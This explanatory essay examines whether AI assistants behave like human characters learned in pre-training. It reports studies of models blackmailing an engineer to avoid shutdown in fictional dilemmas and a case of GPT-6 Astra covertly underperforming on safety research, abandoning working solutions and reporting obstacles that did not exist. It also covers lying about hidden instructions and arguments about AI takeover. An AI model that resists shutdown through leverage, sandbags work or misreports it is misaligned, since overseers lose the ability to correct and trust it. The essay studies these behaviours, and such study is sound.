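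Several other results fit this account. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model, trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how their developers intended them to behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had been given different documents. In the calculation above, this corresponds to starting with different weights and then updating on the same evidence.

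The theory also leads to unusual advice for developers. They might train a model to keep its instructions secret by having it reply that it has no instructions, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

### Signs of the character inside the network

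If post-training refines a character that the model had already learned, the assistant should use many of the same internal representations as characters in stories. There is a good deal of evidence that it does. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's thoughts is active in stories about people who conceal something and when the assistant fails to reveal information it has.

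Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal features of a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. One feature that had become more active also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increased the model's bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. This is the best internal evidence for the character explanation of the insecure-code results, because it links the change to characters in the pre-training data and shows that the link affects the model's behaviour.

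Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' activity that separates the assistant from other characters, with helpful human professionals near the assistant's end. The direction already exists before post-training, which suggests that developers chose a place for the assistant among characters the model could already produce. Pushing the activity away from the assistant's end made models stop identifying as AI assistants, and emotional conversations could cause a similar drift. So even if we know the assistant's usual character well, the model may be playing a different one when it talks to a distressed user.

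The emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also support the theory, since patterns derived from stories about other characters changed what the assistant did. Human psychology correctly predicts that a more desperate assistant will be more likely to resort to blackmail. It is less reliable at predicting how long such a state lasts, because the patterns can change from one token to the next.

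Models sometimes express emotions that don't help with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the network predicts how a person would feel in the assistant's position. They warn against training a warm, friendly assistant to deny having emotions, because a friendly person who did so would seem to be hiding something, and the model might learn that the assistant is insincere.

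However, researchers may be finding mostly evidence that supports the theory. Representations that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than those it creates, so today's tools could miss the least human ones. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. But this count doesn't show how much those features matter, and some concern important behaviour such as refusing requests.

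### Mistakes that no character would make

Models also do things that no plausible character would do. Some that were good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make some models comply with harmful requests, though it's hard to imagine such a string persuading a person.

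Marks and colleagues think these cases are compatible with their theory. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the right temperature. In the same way, a network that can't count the letters in a word can't produce an assistant that counts them correctly. The answers about 3 + 5 could come from a network combining two incompatible predictions about the assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it says "no" to questions that look like tricks. Marks and colleagues compare the gibberish to what an author might write when drunk.

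Each of these explanations is reasonable, but together they make the theory harder to test. If we attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to a fault in the network, no behaviour could count against the theory. One way to avoid this is to predict which oddities will disappear as models improve, since mistakes that come from a network's limited ability should become rarer. If strange behaviour first appears in a more capable model, limited ability is a much less convincing explanation for it.

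### Three cases from 2026

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests, averaged over three sets of scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

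They got an equally good result with about one twenty-eighth as much text by using very different examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant never made the choice itself in these examples, but it behaved better when it later had to. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

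We would expect a person who has learned to give wise advice to follow it at least some of the time, and the experiment found a strong connection between giving such advice and acting on it. But training on near-copies of the test could nearly eliminate blackmail without improving the model's behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

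In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. We wouldn't expect a person to become less ethical because someone called them by the wrong name, but a network continuing a story might behave worse, because the new name suggests a different character and many fictional AIs behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues think that models fall back on such stories when their safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

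Treating a model as a human character doesn't always predict what it does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training models, between pre-training and post-training, on documents about AIs that behaved well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made models behave worse in situations like those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the models learned to reason. In more realistic tests, models trained on either kind of document behaved about equally well. Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect, perhaps because they described Claude's own values in detail, but the two companies also used different models and tests.

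Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less optimistic, despite being one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carry over badly, but Lindsey's account suggests that their best results are not typical, and that developers can't assume they have changed a model's character because its behaviour has changed in a few situations.

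In the third case, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI published its findings in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers gave Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

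Further figures come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings:

| Attempts included | Gap between the two kinds of task |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubt is related to the poor work, but leaving out those attempts can't show that the doubt caused it. An experiment gives somewhat better evidence. When the researchers told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. A manager who told a reluctant employee to be careful would probably hope for better work, but might also make the employee more worried about the task.

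Many people found it natural to explain Astra's behavior in human terms. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was "uncomfortable" training other models to get around safeguards. Much safety research involves work that looks suspicious, so a character that had learned to avoid harm might well be uneasy about it. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that a well-aligned model would say it didn't want to help. The human explanation accounts better for which tasks Astra did badly than for why it concealed its poor work.

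Training may explain the concealment. IT之家 reports that the gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. In at least some tests, one of the programs that scored Astra's answers also gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for refusing or doing the whole task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this scoring caused the behaviour. If it did, a human-like worry and a reward for hiding it would both have contributed. Limited ability is an unlikely explanation, because the problem appeared in the more capable of the two models.

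| Case | What a human reading would predict | What an alien reading would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Claude to give ethical advice | Better behaviour when it faces a dilemma itself | Better advice, with little effect on its own behaviour | Bad behaviour fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Shaping Claude's character | Changes across many situations | Changes only in situations like those in training | Often only narrow changes |
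| Presenting Astra's tasks as safety research | Equal work, or open objections | Failures that needn't follow human concerns, hidden if hiding paid | Worse work, linked to ethical doubt and mostly unannounced |

On this evidence, the human reading fits the first case best, the alien reading fits the second best, and neither fits the third very well. I would not add up the rows as a score, because an advocate of either reading could have made somewhat different predictions beforehand. OpenAI found no sign in Astra's written reasoning that it was deliberately obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives it never wrote down. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so that uncertainty is growing.

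### Does a human identity fit an AI?

A human character comes with assumptions that are false of a model. A person has one body, one continuous life and memories that carry over from day to day, whereas a model can hold thousands of conversations at once and often remembers nothing from one to the next. If the assistant says it is afraid of being shut down, it isn't clear whether it means the end of the conversation, the withdrawal of the model or the deletion of its parameters. A human character will tend to treat all three as death, because that is the closest human equivalent.

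Some of the resulting errors are harmless. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has described making mistakes on a laptop that it doesn't have. The assistant can also borrow from fictional AIs, which may be worse. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a well-known example from stories about AI takeover. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

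Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that neither "someone" nor "something" seems right for Claude. She interprets its behaviour psychologically, but looks to its training where she might look to a person's childhood. If Claude hesitates, for example, she might ask whether her wording sounded slightly harmful. This seems a better way to think about Astra than asking only what a reluctant employee would do, because training a model to avoid anything resembling misuse could produce the same worry.

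Marks and colleagues want developers to write about new kinds of character, such as an AI that is comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies of itself. This might remove some false assumptions, but it would also make the model harder to predict. We can predict a kind, cautious person fairly well because we have met many such people and the model's training data includes many of them. Nobody has much experience of a character that doesn't mind being copied or deleted. The better the character fits the model's real situation, the less our knowledge of people will help us predict what it does.

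### Must safe behaviour come from human-like motives?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pre-training, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives us little protection. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that human data make human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but they expect its behaviour to come from a complicated set of drives only loosely related to those concepts. They compare the benefit of human data to asking monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, which is enormously easier than the whole play but still hopeless.

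The comparison with monkeys assumes that training comes nowhere near its target, which is what the two sides disagree about. Monkeys get no feedback, whereas training repeatedly corrects a model that can already tell kindness from cruelty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that a drive that looks like kindness in every test might lead to something else once an AI becomes much more capable and has options it never had in training.

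The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, shares some of this concern. He thinks it plausible that current models' motives are quite strange, an impression he gets from odd transcripts of OpenAI's models. But he doubts that safety requires human-like motives. In his view, an AI would need almost exactly the right values if it reshaped the whole future to suit them, but one that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power can have stranger motives, as long as they lead it to reject those chances in the situations it actually meets.

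Carlsmith illustrates this with a made-up concept, "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. For example, it might permit false statements in rhyming verse. An AI guided by schmonesty would be strange, but it would still answer truthfully if its developers asked in prose whether it had copied itself to another computer. Similarly, two people can disagree about what honesty requires in unusual cases and both be trustworthy in ordinary ones. He also compares the problem to recognising cats. Image models make some mistakes that people wouldn't, but they can still recognise most new pictures of cats. Small errors in the concept would matter more if we searched for the most cat-like image possible, because the search might find the images where the concept is wrong.

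Carlsmith adds that human-like motives wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even an AI that shared our long-term goals perfectly would, by the usual argument, have a reason to take control, because that would help it achieve them. He also thinks pessimists treat the evidence unevenly when they count strange incidents as signs of danger but don't count good behaviour in new situations as a sign of safety.

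Carlsmith concedes, however, that alien motives make a model harder to predict, and that relying on them in an AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Suppose it meets a million situations in which it could cause serious harm, and its version of honesty fails in one of every 100,000. It would then fail seriously about ten times, even though the same error rate would be excellent for recognising cats. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of a model went wrong, most of the others could help deal with them. This will work less well if the failures have a common cause. Copies share the same parameters, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all.

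According to a 2023 argument called the anthropomorphic AI dilemma, an AI with human-level abilities could be dangerous whether or not it works much as people do inside. If it does, developers could quite easily make it far more capable, for example by letting thousands of copies share every useful idea. If it doesn't, people will struggle to understand what it is trying to do, because they couldn't use their own minds as a template for it, as they do with one another. They could learn only its habits, which might change in new situations.

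The argument allows for systems between these extremes, and the persona selection model describes one. Its assistant has human-like traits, but the network that produces it can run as thousands of copies and solve problems by unfamiliar methods. Such a system could have both problems, becoming more capable very quickly while people understood only part of what it was doing. The dilemma also concerns the source of a mind's abilities, not traits such as kindness or a quick temper. Knowing that an assistant has a careful engineer's character might help us predict whether it will report a fault in a bridge, but not what kind of bridge it will design.
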